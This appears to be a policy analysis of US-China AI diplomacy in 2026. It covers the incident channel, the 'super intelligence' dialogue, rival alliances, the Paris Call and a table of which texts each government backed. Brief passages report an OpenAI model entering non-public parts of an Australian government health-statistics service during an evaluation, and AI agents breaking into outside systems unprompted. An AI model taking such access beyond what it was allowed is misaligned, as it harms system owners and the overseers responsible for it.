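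The White House published its fact sheet late on Friday, September 25, and the Chinese government published its own text on Saturday. ChinaTechNews quotes the AI passages from both.

| Point | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
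| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The sentences come in the same order and differ in only a few words, so officials almost certainly negotiated them together. That makes the dialogue and the incident channel the firmest AI commitments of the three meetings, close in strength to a joint statement. Kelly and colleagues wrote that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement, but they published a few hours before the fact sheet. The two governments have still not issued a joint document.

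The passage is also very short, and either government could fulfil it by attending a meeting and giving the other a telephone number. The two governments do not name a particular risk or promise to limit, test or inspect any system. The passage does not include Bessent's concern from May about non-state actors or Xi's phrase about human control.

### "Super intelligence" and "by November"

According to CBS News, the White House also said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese government has not adopted the term. Its own text, published a day later, uses "AI" every time, as do Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a short bulletin on the agreement, and the Chinese readout of the November meeting. Perhaps Xi politely accepted that Trump would use the term, and the White House reported this as an agreement.

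Trump uses "superintelligence" as a new name for AI, and the Chinese wording confirms that the talks are about AI in general. Researchers normally use the word for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human. The White House title is therefore no evidence that the two governments have opened talks specifically about such a system, or that either fears one.

The choice of term could still cause problems in the incident channel. If American officials ever took "SI" to mean only the most advanced systems, they would not count an accident with an ordinary model as an "SI incident", even though Chinese officials would count it as an "AI incident".

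The difference between "by November" and "in November" is smaller, since both phrases give roughly the same deadline. An exchange in October would have met the American wording but not the Chinese, and a strict reader could take "by November" to mean before the month began. Neither government seems to have treated the difference as important.

At the same summit, the two governments agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026). The memorandum is separate from the AI channel. An accident with an AI-controlled weapon might fall under either, and neither government has explained how the two would work together.

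Within days, American officials were playing down the agreement. Stan quotes a post by Kratsios saying that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". On September 29 Trump told an audience in Washington that he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because doing so would make it harder for American companies to stay ahead, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. Neither man withdrew from the dialogue or the channel. Their remarks are compatible with the September text, in which the two governments promise only to talk and to set up a way of reporting incidents.

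### What an incident channel needs

Such a channel might be used for incidents like one in June 2026, when an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for health insurance statistics during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

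Suppose the service had belonged to a Chinese ministry. Its security staff would have seen an intrusion coming from American servers, and might reasonably have suspected the American government. A warning from Washington could have helped, but only if several things had happened in order:

1. OpenAI notices what its model has done and tells the US government.
2. American officials decide that the incident is serious enough to report.
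3. They reach a designated office in Beijing that answers at any hour and can pass the message to people with authority.
4. They explain which systems the model entered, whether it is still running and what OpenAI is doing to stop it.
5. Chinese officials acknowledge the warning, compare it with their own evidence and tell Washington how they plan to respond.
6. Once the incident is over, both sides review it and change the procedure if it worked badly.

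In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing body through which the two countries would agree on definitions of AI risks and incidents, share information routinely, set notification procedures and consult after an incident. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two armed forces discuss safety at sea. They argue that such arrangements survive when meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both sides benefit in practical ways.

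Very little of this exists in public for the channel that Trump and Xi agreed to.

| What the channel needs | What the governments have made public |
|---|---|
| Contacts in each capital | Nothing |
| A threshold for sending an alert | Only "SI incidents" or "AI incidents"; Bessent adds that they must be serious |
| Contents of an alert | Nothing |
| A procedure after an alert | Nothing |
| A starting date | None; in November Bessent described the countries as still establishing the channel |

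The governments may have settled some of these points privately, and they would have good reason not to publish the names and numbers of duty officers. But a completely secret threshold would not work well, because AI companies would have to know it to report incidents to their own governments in time.

The threshold for sending an alert is also the hardest part to agree on. If it is too low, officials will send so many trivial alerts that the other side learns to ignore them. If it is too high, the other government may have already noticed the damage and blamed someone before the first alert arrives. Each government also has a motive to stay quiet, because a warning reveals to its main rival what its models can do and that a company has lost control of one.

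Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The comparison is somewhat too generous, because Washington and Moscow broadly agreed on what a missile launch was and why it was urgent. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that Washington and Beijing have no shared criteria for when an AI incident warrants notice and no common understanding of how to respond. Even with a working line, one of them could therefore mistake a technical failure for an attack.

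Bessent has described a narrower scope than the September texts do, saying that each government would warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. It is unclear whether that includes a criminal group misusing a model that anyone can download, although the purpose he gave for the talks in May was to keep models away from such groups.

### Shenzhen, November

In a speech in early November, Bessent presented the dialogue as a way to protect both countries from AI risks and prevent misunderstandings between them, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). According to EconoTimes, he also expected the American side to raise checks on advanced systems before release and human authority over consequential decisions, neither of which China's public summary listed.

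The presidents met in Shenzhen on November 19, during the APEC summit. Trump then told NBC that they had discussed super intelligence and that both had a strong interest in it. "We think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails," he said, but added that they "didn't get into the definition". These quotations come from *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) by BigGo Finance, a news aggregator, so the exact wording is less certain than the substance.

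Without a definition, "minimum guardrails" could mean anything from a ban on automated nuclear launch to advice for companies. Trump's other remarks that day suggest something modest. He told the APEC meeting that the United States opposed global regulation that might control the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Still, he was now endorsing some safeguard in principle, whereas eight weeks earlier, on September 24, he had wanted to leave AI exactly where it was.

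The Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), contains one sentence on AI, in which Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control".

| Point | American accounts | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Television interviews with Trump and Bessent | Written summary |
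| Safeguards | Both leaders favour "at least minimum guardrails" | The two countries should guard against AI safety risks |
| Human control | Humans involved in military decisions | AI always "under human control" |
| Military use | Named | Not named |
| Status | An agreement between the presidents | Xi's own proposal |

The last row matters most for judging what they agreed. The Chinese readout records an agreement to draw up an action plan for relations in general, but it lists the sentence on AI among Xi's remarks and doesn't mention AI in its summary of Trump's. So the readout doesn't confirm that both men accepted the "minimum guardrails", though Xi was evidently asking for safeguards of some kind.

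### Does any Chinese text confirm Bessent's account?

Bessent described the agreement to CNBC on November 20, after returning from Shenzhen, and counted it among the major achievements of Trump's trip. His wording varied during the interview. At one point he said that super intelligence "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne.

In all of Bessent's versions, a person should take part before a major operation begins. An officer could satisfy that by ordering an attack and then leaving software to choose every target. The broadest version, which covers "any military decisions", would rule this out if "involved" means more than giving the first order, but Bessent did not explain the word. The Reuters report carried by AsiaOne also mentions "other safeguards" without naming any. A week later, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military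 AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

No known Chinese text confirms the agreement. Xi's sentence about human control is the closest, and it could include armed forces, since "always" presumably covers wartime. But it also repeats a standing Chinese position. Wu Zhaohui used almost the same words about AI in general at Bletchley in 2023, so Xi may not be making a new promise about weapons.

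Xi may have accepted the military principle but preferred not to publish it. Or Trump may have raised it, as Bessent's expected agenda suggests, and Xi may have replied with his usual line, which the Americans then reported as agreement. Bessent may also have spoken imprecisely at the end of a long trip.

The second explanation is the most likely. China has little reason to hide such a principle, because it has argued since 2018 that lethal weapons should not be fully autonomous. In 2024 it also published the Lima commitment on nuclear weapons within a day. It had a similar chance to take credit for a responsible position in Shenzhen, but didn't. Bessent may still be right, but until Beijing publishes something, his account is good evidence of what the Trump administration is willing to say and only weak evidence of what China has accepted.

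### Did the November dialogue take place?

There is no public report that the exchange has taken place. On November 17, EconoTimes reported that the governments had not announced a date for it. Officials may have met without announcing it, but that would be a change from September, when Xinhua reported the New York talks within a day.

The September texts do not specify who has to take part in an exchange, so either government could claim that the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen counted as one, though neither seems to have done so. If officials did not meet, both governments missed the only deadline they had set, but a few weeks' delay would not mean much after the slow start earlier in the year.

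Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit at Trump's golf club in Miami. The known business is trade. According to AsiaOne, they still have to finish tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports on each side and decide the future of their tariff truce, which expires in January. They have no known plan to announce anything on AI. The summit is also unlikely to produce strong AI rules because, according to Stan, the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI.

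### A first step, or a by-product of trade talks?

Many specialists on both sides have welcomed the talks as a first step towards managing shared dangers. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) called the May agreement a significant outcome that had received too little attention. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, thought it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks on AI. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, described the Beijing meeting as moving AI into a more pragmatic framework.

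The timing gives this view some support. By September, both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents had broken into outside systems without being told to. Leaders in both countries were at first suspicious of warnings about AI. Trump called fears about human extinction a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese officials and state-backed media accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of "fearmongering" to help the United States, according to ChinaTechNews. The two governments nevertheless agreed on an incident channel. A government can doubt that AI threatens human extinction and still worry that a runaway agent might break into one of its ministries and start a crisis.

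Other evidence suggests that AI was a side issue in trade diplomacy. Economic officials led the talks, and China's commerce ministry planned the follow-up work under the trade mechanism. Both presidents also wanted the year's meetings to go well, and a dialogue is easy to announce when larger disputes remain unresolved. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, concluded in *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) that strategic competition between the two countries was unchanged after the Beijing meeting.

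The role of the trade officials does not prove that the two governments were unconcerned about AI. Bessent and He were already meeting regularly, and governments that were alarmed about AI and in a hurry might well have used them too. China had reportedly asked for technical talks, which it would hardly have needed if it wanted only a line in a communiqué. By September the dialogue had its own name in both governments' texts, so it may eventually separate from the trade talks.

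There may also have been less friendly motives. Former American officials told the South China Morning Post that the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's progress and weaknesses in AI (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Chinese commentators thought Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing the AI race (Asia Times, 2026). Gathering intelligence is compatible with reducing risk, and American and Soviet negotiators did both for decades. But it gives each side a reason to attend while revealing as little as possible, and an incident channel can't work if both sides withhold information.

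On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese organisations rent. The presidents held hands and briefly hugged in Shenzhen, but the dispute over chips remained (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) counted the new controls among the main tests of the improved relationship.

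The controls are poor evidence that the safety talks were insincere, because a government that considers advanced AI dangerous has an extra reason to keep it from a rival. In the interview where he described the military agreement, Bessent also said that American laboratories had to stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He was treating China as both a partner in avoiding one danger and the source of another. The controls do make it harder to exchange technical information, since each side will suspect that the other wants it for competitive reasons. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted by EconoTimes, suggested starting with limited exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive.

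For now, the record fits the trade explanation somewhat better. The governments have named a dialogue and announced a channel, the steps that make a summit look successful. They have not visibly done the work that would matter only if they expected to use the channel, such as appointing contacts, defining what counts as an incident or holding the next session on time. But two months is a short time to build such a system from nothing, and some of the work may be happening in private, so this could change quickly.

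## Which AI texts has each backed without the other, and which have both avoided?

Outside their talks with each other, the United States and China have each recruited partners for their own AI texts and organizations. The American ones are mostly about supply chains and growth, while the Chinese ones stress development and a larger say for poorer countries. The other government rarely had a real chance to join, so its absence usually isn't a refusal. The Paris Call of November 2026 is harder to classify because a senior American official took part in the meeting that produced it, but neither government signed.

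| Text or body | Backed by | Severe risks | Could the other join? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | China | Human control, misuse by terrorists | Nothing to sign |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | United States (signature only) | Only as risks to rights and democracy | China was not eligible to sign |
| Network of AI safety institutes, 2024 | United States | Yes, through research and testing | No known invitation |
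| BRICS statement on AI, 2025 | China | Mostly general | United States is not a member |
| Pax Silica Declaration, 2025 | United States | None | No known invitation |
| AI Opportunity statement, 2026 | United States | None | No known invitation |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, 2026 | China | Unclear | Unclear |
| Paris Call, 2026 | Neither | Yes, in some detail | United States yes, China unclear |

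### The network of AI safety institutes

The Biden administration launched a standing network of safety institutes at a meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, to put into practice the Seoul leaders' annex on cooperation between them. The founding members were the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the European Union. They planned to research together, develop common ways of testing models, agree on how to interpret the results and help countries with less expertise take part.

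This body deals more with severe risks than any other that Washington has backed without Beijing, since some of its members test models for dangerous capabilities in their own countries. The first joint exercise focused less on such risks, with testers from three of the institutes checking an open model from Meta for academic knowledge, invented answers and performance in different languages.

The members have since renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name drops the word "safety", as the American institute's new name does, and emphasizes measuring what models can do. The Trump administration has stayed in the network.

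China was not a founding member, and there is no sign that anyone invited it. Kenya joined without having endorsed the leaders' texts from Seoul, so the organisers could evidently choose members that hadn't endorsed them. China didn't announce a comparable body of its own until around the time of the Paris summit in 2025, so the organisers had a practical reason to leave it out as well as a political one.

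### A treaty on human rights

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened a convention on AI for signature on September 5, 2024, and the United States signed it that day. Unlike nearly everything else in this record, the convention is a treaty that binds the countries that ratify it. There is no sign that the United States has ratified it, and ratification is very unlikely under Trump.

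Governments that ratify the convention must identify and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, taking into account how severe and likely the harm is. They must also consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. Those duties could cover a system capable of killing large numbers of people, but the convention is about people's rights in their dealings with governments and companies, and it does not name any catastrophe. It excludes national defence and lets governments exempt activities that protect national security.

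China could not have signed the convention, which was open only to the Council's members, the European Union and the outside countries that had helped draft it, such as the United States, Canada and Japan. Other countries can join only later, by invitation and with the consent of every party.

### Pax Silica and the AI Opportunity statement

The Trump administration's main AI alliance is Pax Silica, which India joined during the New Delhi summit. Silica is the compound that manufacturers refine into silicon for chips (Korea Times, 2025). The United States and six partners signed the founding declaration in December 2025. The alliance had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF.

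The *Pax Silica Declaration*, as reproduced by the Lithuanian government, treats frontier models as one layer of a supply chain that also includes minerals, chips and energy. The signatories call trustworthy systems essential to their security, but the dangers they describe are economic: excessive dependence on unreliable suppliers, "overcapacity and unfair dumping practices", and outsiders gaining control of sensitive technology. They don't mention accidents, weapons or loss of control.

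They do not mention China either, but these are the usual Western complaints about its economy, and Beijing could hardly have signed a text that repeats them. Japan's foreign ministry described the initiative as cooperation among "like-minded countries" in *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second "Pax Silica Summit"* (2026). Tanner and colleagues note that Taiwan endorsed the principles through a separate joint statement, which would have made Chinese membership even harder.

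The United States and 34 other governments signed another text, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, at the alliance's second summit, in Washington on June 25 and 26, 2026. In the version published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the signatories support "pro-growth" regulation, joint investment in data centres and energy, and possible joint exports of their AI technology. They want people to be able to "test, deploy, and scale" secure and trusted AI, but testing here seems to mean trying out products. They do not mention severe risks.

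Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state who runs Pax Silica, said that governments should approach AI mainly through "the lens of opportunity" rather than restriction. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reports him saying that the administration viewed AI's dangers "in a practical way", as threats to critical infrastructure and cybersecurity. He said it was carefully managing the release of the most advanced models so that friends and partners did not get attacked.

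That same month, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said officials had warned that the models could be compromised and could fall into the wrong hands. The order is some evidence that the administration took the danger seriously, and much stronger evidence than anything in the opportunity statement. But the order may also have reflected the administration's dispute with Anthropic, which Trump had called a "radical left" company after it refused to remove protections from its technology.

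In November 2026 the administration tried to widen Pax Silica into a broader pact on economic security. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reports that EU countries objected to the pact's vague definitions, the risk to their freedom to regulate and the American use of the word "superintelligence". Ten countries, none of them in the EU, signed the resulting San Francisco Declaration on November 15. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) lists the proposed working groups, including one on "SI security and resilience".

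That group could in principle take up the behaviour of dangerous models, but the dangers in the declaration come from hostile actors, who might steal technology for military advantage or disrupt ports, power networks and data systems. They could do very large damage even if every AI system behaved as its makers intended.

### What China has built

Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative covers development, but it also calls for AI to remain under human control at all times, for testing based on levels of risk, and for countries to work together against misuse by terrorists, extremists and organised criminals. This last aim is close to the purpose Scott Bessent gave for the American talks with China in 2026. The initiative is less specific about such misuse than the Seoul ministers' statement, because it does not describe what these groups might do with AI.

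The initiative is one government's proposal, with no list of endorsers, so the United States had nothing to refuse. The United States probably would not have endorsed the text anyway. China also uses the text to oppose exclusive groups and technological barriers, its usual complaint against Washington.

BRICS leaders adopted their statement on AI governance in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025. They wanted the United Nations at the centre of AI governance and stressed sovereignty, fair access to the technology and the needs of developing countries. They also discussed reducing AI's risks, mostly in general terms. Because the statement is a compromise between governments with different interests, it is weaker evidence of Chinese thinking than Xi's initiative. Two BRICS members, India and the United Arab Emirates, later signed the San Francisco Declaration, which suggests that countries courted by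 both powers see little need to choose between them.

China's most ambitious project is the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it at the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, and Xi promoted it at that year's APEC summit, where the United States skipped the leaders' sessions. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed the founding agreement at the 2026 conference in July, and that the organisation will probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. Asia Times reports AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly from the Global South, at the same event. The two figures probably describe the same group, with China included only in the first.

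An agreement to found an international organisation is normally a treaty, so these governments may have accepted legal duties, even if only to pay their share and send delegates. It is unclear how far the organisation will deal with severe risks. Chinese officials present it as a platform for countries to cooperate on innovation, but an action plan that China's economic planning agency released at the conference includes "security governance" among its eight areas, alongside computing power and open ecosystems. The Chinese term is probably *anquan*, which also covers safety.

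It is also unclear whether China invited the United States. Li made his proposal publicly, and nothing obvious barred the United States from applying, but there is no record of an invitation or a refusal. The Trump administration would almost certainly have declined an invitation, given what Michael Kratsios has said about global governance of AI.

Beijing is now setting up the organisation as a separate body with a few dozen partners, which complicates the idea that it stays out of summit texts because it prefers the United Nations. Chinese officials can argue that the new body complements the UN, but a government that strictly objected to working outside the UN would not have done this. Beijing seems to care at least as much about who leads a project as about which forum hosts it.

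### What the Paris Call promises

Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting on advanced AI at the Élysée Palace on November 9, 2026, with many of the roughly 50 participants joining by video. The resulting text, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), returns to subjects that the Seoul ministers covered but France's 2025 summit statement left out.

The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The framework will focus on dangerous misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on risks from "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". This wording is plainer than anything in the Bletchley Declaration. The signatories also agree to publish their evaluation findings in a standard format, except for sensitive ones, and to create a shared public collection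 of tests and results.

The promises are looser for companies. Developers will support testing by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company could read that as permission to go on as before. The promise to build ways of shutting down a model is stronger because it also covers training and internal use, when outsiders may not know that the model exists. The Seoul ministers' frameworks did not seem to cover those stages.

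The signatories call rapid alert systems "essential" and commit themselves to early warning, but the details are weaker. They only "recognize the value" of classifying incidents in the same way, sharing timely information about serious ones, and exploring whether a new mechanism would help. Trump and Xi had gone further in one respect six weeks earlier, when they agreed to set up a channel. But the Paris signatories say they would report serious cyber incidents, failures of control over AI, and early signs of serious harm, while Washington and Beijing have not said what they would report.

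The text sets no deadlines and no shared limits on risk. The French safety organisation CeSIA said it lacked teeth, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### Who signed, and why the two governments did not

Six countries signed at first: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) also lists ten companies and four research and campaign groups, and leaves the text open to new endorsements. A day later, the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) had added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, making nine countries. The Dutch list has only nine companies because it omits Sakana AI, a Japanese firm.

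OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, three of the most important American AI companies, signed a text that their government did not accept. Google and Meta did not sign, and no Chinese company is on either list.

Neither government has given a public reason. The American absence is more informative, because Bessent took part in the meeting and the United States could presumably have signed. Macron wrote afterwards that he had obtained commitments from everyone on evaluation, alerts and the responsibility of developers. Bessent may have made such commitments, but the United States did not sign them.

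Washington may have disliked several parts of the text. The signatories want a "clear, understandable, and predictable regulatory framework", safety standards overseen by national authorities, and laws that settle who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders. They also credit a UN Security Council meeting on AI with helping to lay the groundwork. The Trump administration has attacked most of these ideas elsewhere. It is less likely to have objected to incident alerts themselves, since it had just proposed an alert system to China, or to early government access to frontier models, which it had asked for in June. As with the 2025 Paris statement, the best guess is that it disliked the multilateral form, though this time nobody present at the talks is known to have said so.

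China's absence is harder to interpret, because nothing shows that a Chinese official attended or that France invited one. The text was open to further endorsements, so Beijing could have asked to join, but not asking is much weaker evidence of opposition than turning down an offer. Beijing would have had familiar reasons to hesitate. The Paris Call relies on independent evaluators and on the safety institutes' network, which is close to what China stayed out of at Bletchley and Seoul. The signatories praise the benefits of open models but also say that people can strip the safeguards from them, a sensitive point for China because its companies release many of the strongest ones.

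Neither the United States nor China signed the Paris Call or the A Coruña text on military AI, two of the more specific documents in this record. A Coruña is the clearer case of avoidance because both governments were invited.

### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain has made the next proposal. On the day of the Paris meeting, Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reported that Britain wanted to take international AI norms to the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, which it will chair in 2027. On November 30 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His proposed "Manchester Compact" would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses.

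Neither Washington nor Beijing is known to have responded, but that means little because the speech was less than a week ago. Both belong to the G20, so this text should reach both, unlike most of the texts that either has backed alone. The G20 works by consensus, so either could block it.

The central principle should be easy for China to accept, since Xi asked for AI to remain under human control as recently as November 19. Independent checks would be harder, for the same reasons as at Seoul. Washington has accepted some human involvement in military decisions, according to Bessent, but it has also asked the G20 not to govern AI. Britain may therefore get both governments to endorse a sentence on human control without getting either to accept the checks.

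## Do the signatures follow the risks that the texts describe?

Of the 19 main AI texts that both the United States and China could have joined, five name catastrophic harm. Both governments backed two of those five and eight of the other 14, whereas they should have agreed most often on the five if shared fear of catastrophe had decided their choices. The gap is too small to prove much, but comparisons between similar texts suggest that China tends to stay out when a text contains detailed demands, and that American choices depend heavily on who is president.

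### How the table works

The table covers statements and resolutions about AI, plus the AI passages that both governments published after leaders' meetings. It omits texts in which AI is a minor subject, such as the Global Digital Compact and the APEC leaders' texts from Shenzhen. It also omits decisions that only fill seats on an existing body or extend it, such as the vote on the UN panel's members, and the 2023 UN vote on autonomous weapons, because both governments almost certainly made the same choices a year later. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists three outcome documents, but China could have joined only the ministers' statement.

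The columns follow these rules:

- A government backed a text if it endorsed, co-sponsored or voted for it, published the same wording as the other government, or let it pass by consensus. An abstention does not count.
- The sponsor or host is whoever led the drafting or held the meeting.
- A text names catastrophic harm if it mentions mass casualties, weapons of mass destruction, nuclear use or loss of human control over AI systems. The word "catastrophic" is unnecessary, and a general mention of "risks" is not enough.
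- A text creates a duty if it is legally binding, and a body if it sets up a lasting organisation, regular meeting or channel. One-off talks and reports do not count.

A question mark means that the coding is doubtful.

| Date | Text | US | China | Sponsor or host | Names catastrophic harm? | Creates a duty or body? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2023 | REAIM call to action, The Hague | Yes | Yes | Netherlands, South Korea | No? | No |
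| Nov 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Yes | Yes | Britain | Yes | No? |
| Nov 2023 | Political Declaration on military AI (final version) | Yes | No | United States | No? | No |
| Mar 2024 | UN resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Yes | Yes | United States | No | No |
| May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Yes | No | South Korea, Britain | Yes? | No |
| Jul 2024 | UN resolution on AI capacity-building | Yes | Yes | China | No | No |
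| Sep 2024 | REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul | Yes | No | South Korea | Yes | No |
| Nov 2024 | Lima sentence on nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | Both | Yes | No |
| Dec 2024 | UN resolution on autonomous weapons | Yes? | Abstained | Austria | No? | No |
| Dec 2024 | UN resolution on AI in the military domain | Yes? | Yes? | Netherlands, South Korea | No? | No |
| Feb 2025 | Paris summit statement | No | Yes | France, India | No | No? |
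| Aug 2025 | UN resolution on the AI panel and Global Dialogue | By consensus | By consensus | Spain, Costa Rica | No | Body |
| Dec 2025 | UN resolution on autonomous weapons | No | Abstained | Austria | No? | No |
| Dec 2025 | UN resolution on AI in the military domain | No | Yes? | Netherlands, South Korea | No? | No |
| Dec 2025 | UN resolution on AI in nuclear command | No | Abstained | Mexico | Yes | No |
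| Feb 2026 | REAIM *Pathways to Action*, A Coruña | No | No | Spain | No? | No |
| Feb 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | Yes | Yes | India | No | No |
| Jul 2026 | APEC statement on AI, Chengdu | By consensus | By consensus | China | No | No |
| Sep 2026 | Trump–Xi texts on an AI dialogue and incident channel | Yes | Yes | Both | No | Body |

The ministers' statement from the AI Seoul Summit is the hardest to code for catastrophic harm. It refers only to "severe" risks, but both of its examples, chemical or biological weapons and models that evade oversight, fit the definition. Seven military texts cover failures of any size but don't clearly refer to the largest ones, so they count as a no.

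The question marks over votes are there because UN summaries of the military votes don't list the countries that voted yes.

No text in the table creates a legal duty. Even the resolution on nuclear command, in which the Assembly "demands" human control, is only a recommendation. The Bletchley Declaration, as published by the UK government, resolves to support a research network but does not found one. The Paris statement, as published by the office of the Prime Minister of Canada, only reaffirms earlier promises to create two UN bodies. The United States and China both backed the two texts that did create something lasting. The United States accepted the first, on the UN panel and Dialogue, by staying silent, then voted against the panel's members six months later.

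### What the counts show

Of the texts that name catastrophic harm, 40 per cent have the backing of both governments, compared with 57 per cent of those that don't. If China had endorsed the Seoul ministers' statement, the first figure would have been 60 per cent, higher than the second.

Chance alone could easily produce the gap in the table. If we kept the two governments' choices as they are and labelled five of the 19 texts "names catastrophic harm" at random, then in about 44 per cent of cases both governments would have backed two or fewer of the labelled texts.

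Reclassifying the doubtful texts does not support the idea that shared fear leads both governments to sign. If the Seoul ministers' statement counts as not naming catastrophe, both governments backed two of the four texts that name it and eight of the 15 that do not, which are nearly equal shares. If all seven doubtful military texts count as naming catastrophe, both backed four of the 12 texts that name it and six of the seven that do not. This gap is much wider, but if shared fear were the reason, we would expect more joint support for the texts that name catastrophe. The gap probably reflects a general reluctance to accept outside advice about weapons.

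The UN panel resolution and the Chengdu statement inflate the total for milder texts, because they were adopted by consensus and neither government had to do anything to support them. Without those two, both governments backed six of the 12 texts that don't name catastrophe.

The United States and China each backed ten of the 14 texts that do not name catastrophic harm. Of the five that do, the United States backed four and China backed two. But all four of those American endorsements came under Biden, whose administration backed every text in the table that it had the chance to back.

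### Four explanations and what they predict

If both governments feared the same catastrophe and chose which texts to sign on that basis, they would agree more often on texts that mention it. They would probably also still support a later text that describes the same danger in more detail.

If the sponsor mattered most, China would avoid texts led by the United States and its allies, and the United States would avoid those led by China, almost regardless of content.

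If US choices depended mainly on which administration was in office, they would change after January 20, 2025, even on texts that had barely changed. This explanation has no direct implication for China's choices, although China could be reacting to the United States.

If governments decided mainly by how much a text demands of them, they would sign broad principles and drop out as texts added standards, checks or steps towards a treaty. A text counts as demanding here if its signatories accept detailed standards for their own models, weapons or forces, or support talks aimed at binding rules.

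These explanations can all be partly true. The pairs below each hold something constant, but none holds everything constant.

### Bletchley and Seoul

The United States endorsed both the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministers' statement, while China endorsed only the Bletchley Declaration, although the two texts describe similar risks. Both cover problems of control and biological risks, though only the Seoul statement names weapons and only the Bletchley Declaration names cybersecurity. Biden was president and Britain was a host both times.

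A government acting mainly from fear of those dangers should have liked the Seoul text at least as much as the Bletchley one, because in Seoul ministers described more precisely what might go wrong and planned to decide when the risk became unacceptable. The Seoul text also demands more, adding risk thresholds and shared testing data, which can explain the difference. A change of president can't explain it, because none took place between the two texts.

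But South Korea had also joined Britain as host, and China's exclusion from the leaders' meeting may have mattered as much as anything in the ministers' statement. China's absence is therefore some evidence that fear wasn't the deciding factor, but it doesn't show that Beijing was unconcerned.

### Paris and New Delhi

The Trump administration refused to sign the Paris statement but endorsed the New Delhi Declaration a year later. China endorsed both. Neither text names a catastrophe, so the risks they describe cannot explain the American change. A difference in administration cannot explain it by itself either, because the same administration made both decisions.

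A statement's sponsor explains only a little about whether the United States signed it. France is a treaty ally and India is not, so a preference for allies would have led the United States to sign in Paris and refuse in New Delhi. India had also co-chaired the Paris summit. Both texts demanded little, though the Paris text did refer to planned UN bodies. The AI Impact Summit (2026) lists Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel among the endorsers of the New Delhi text, which suggests that it required little of anyone.

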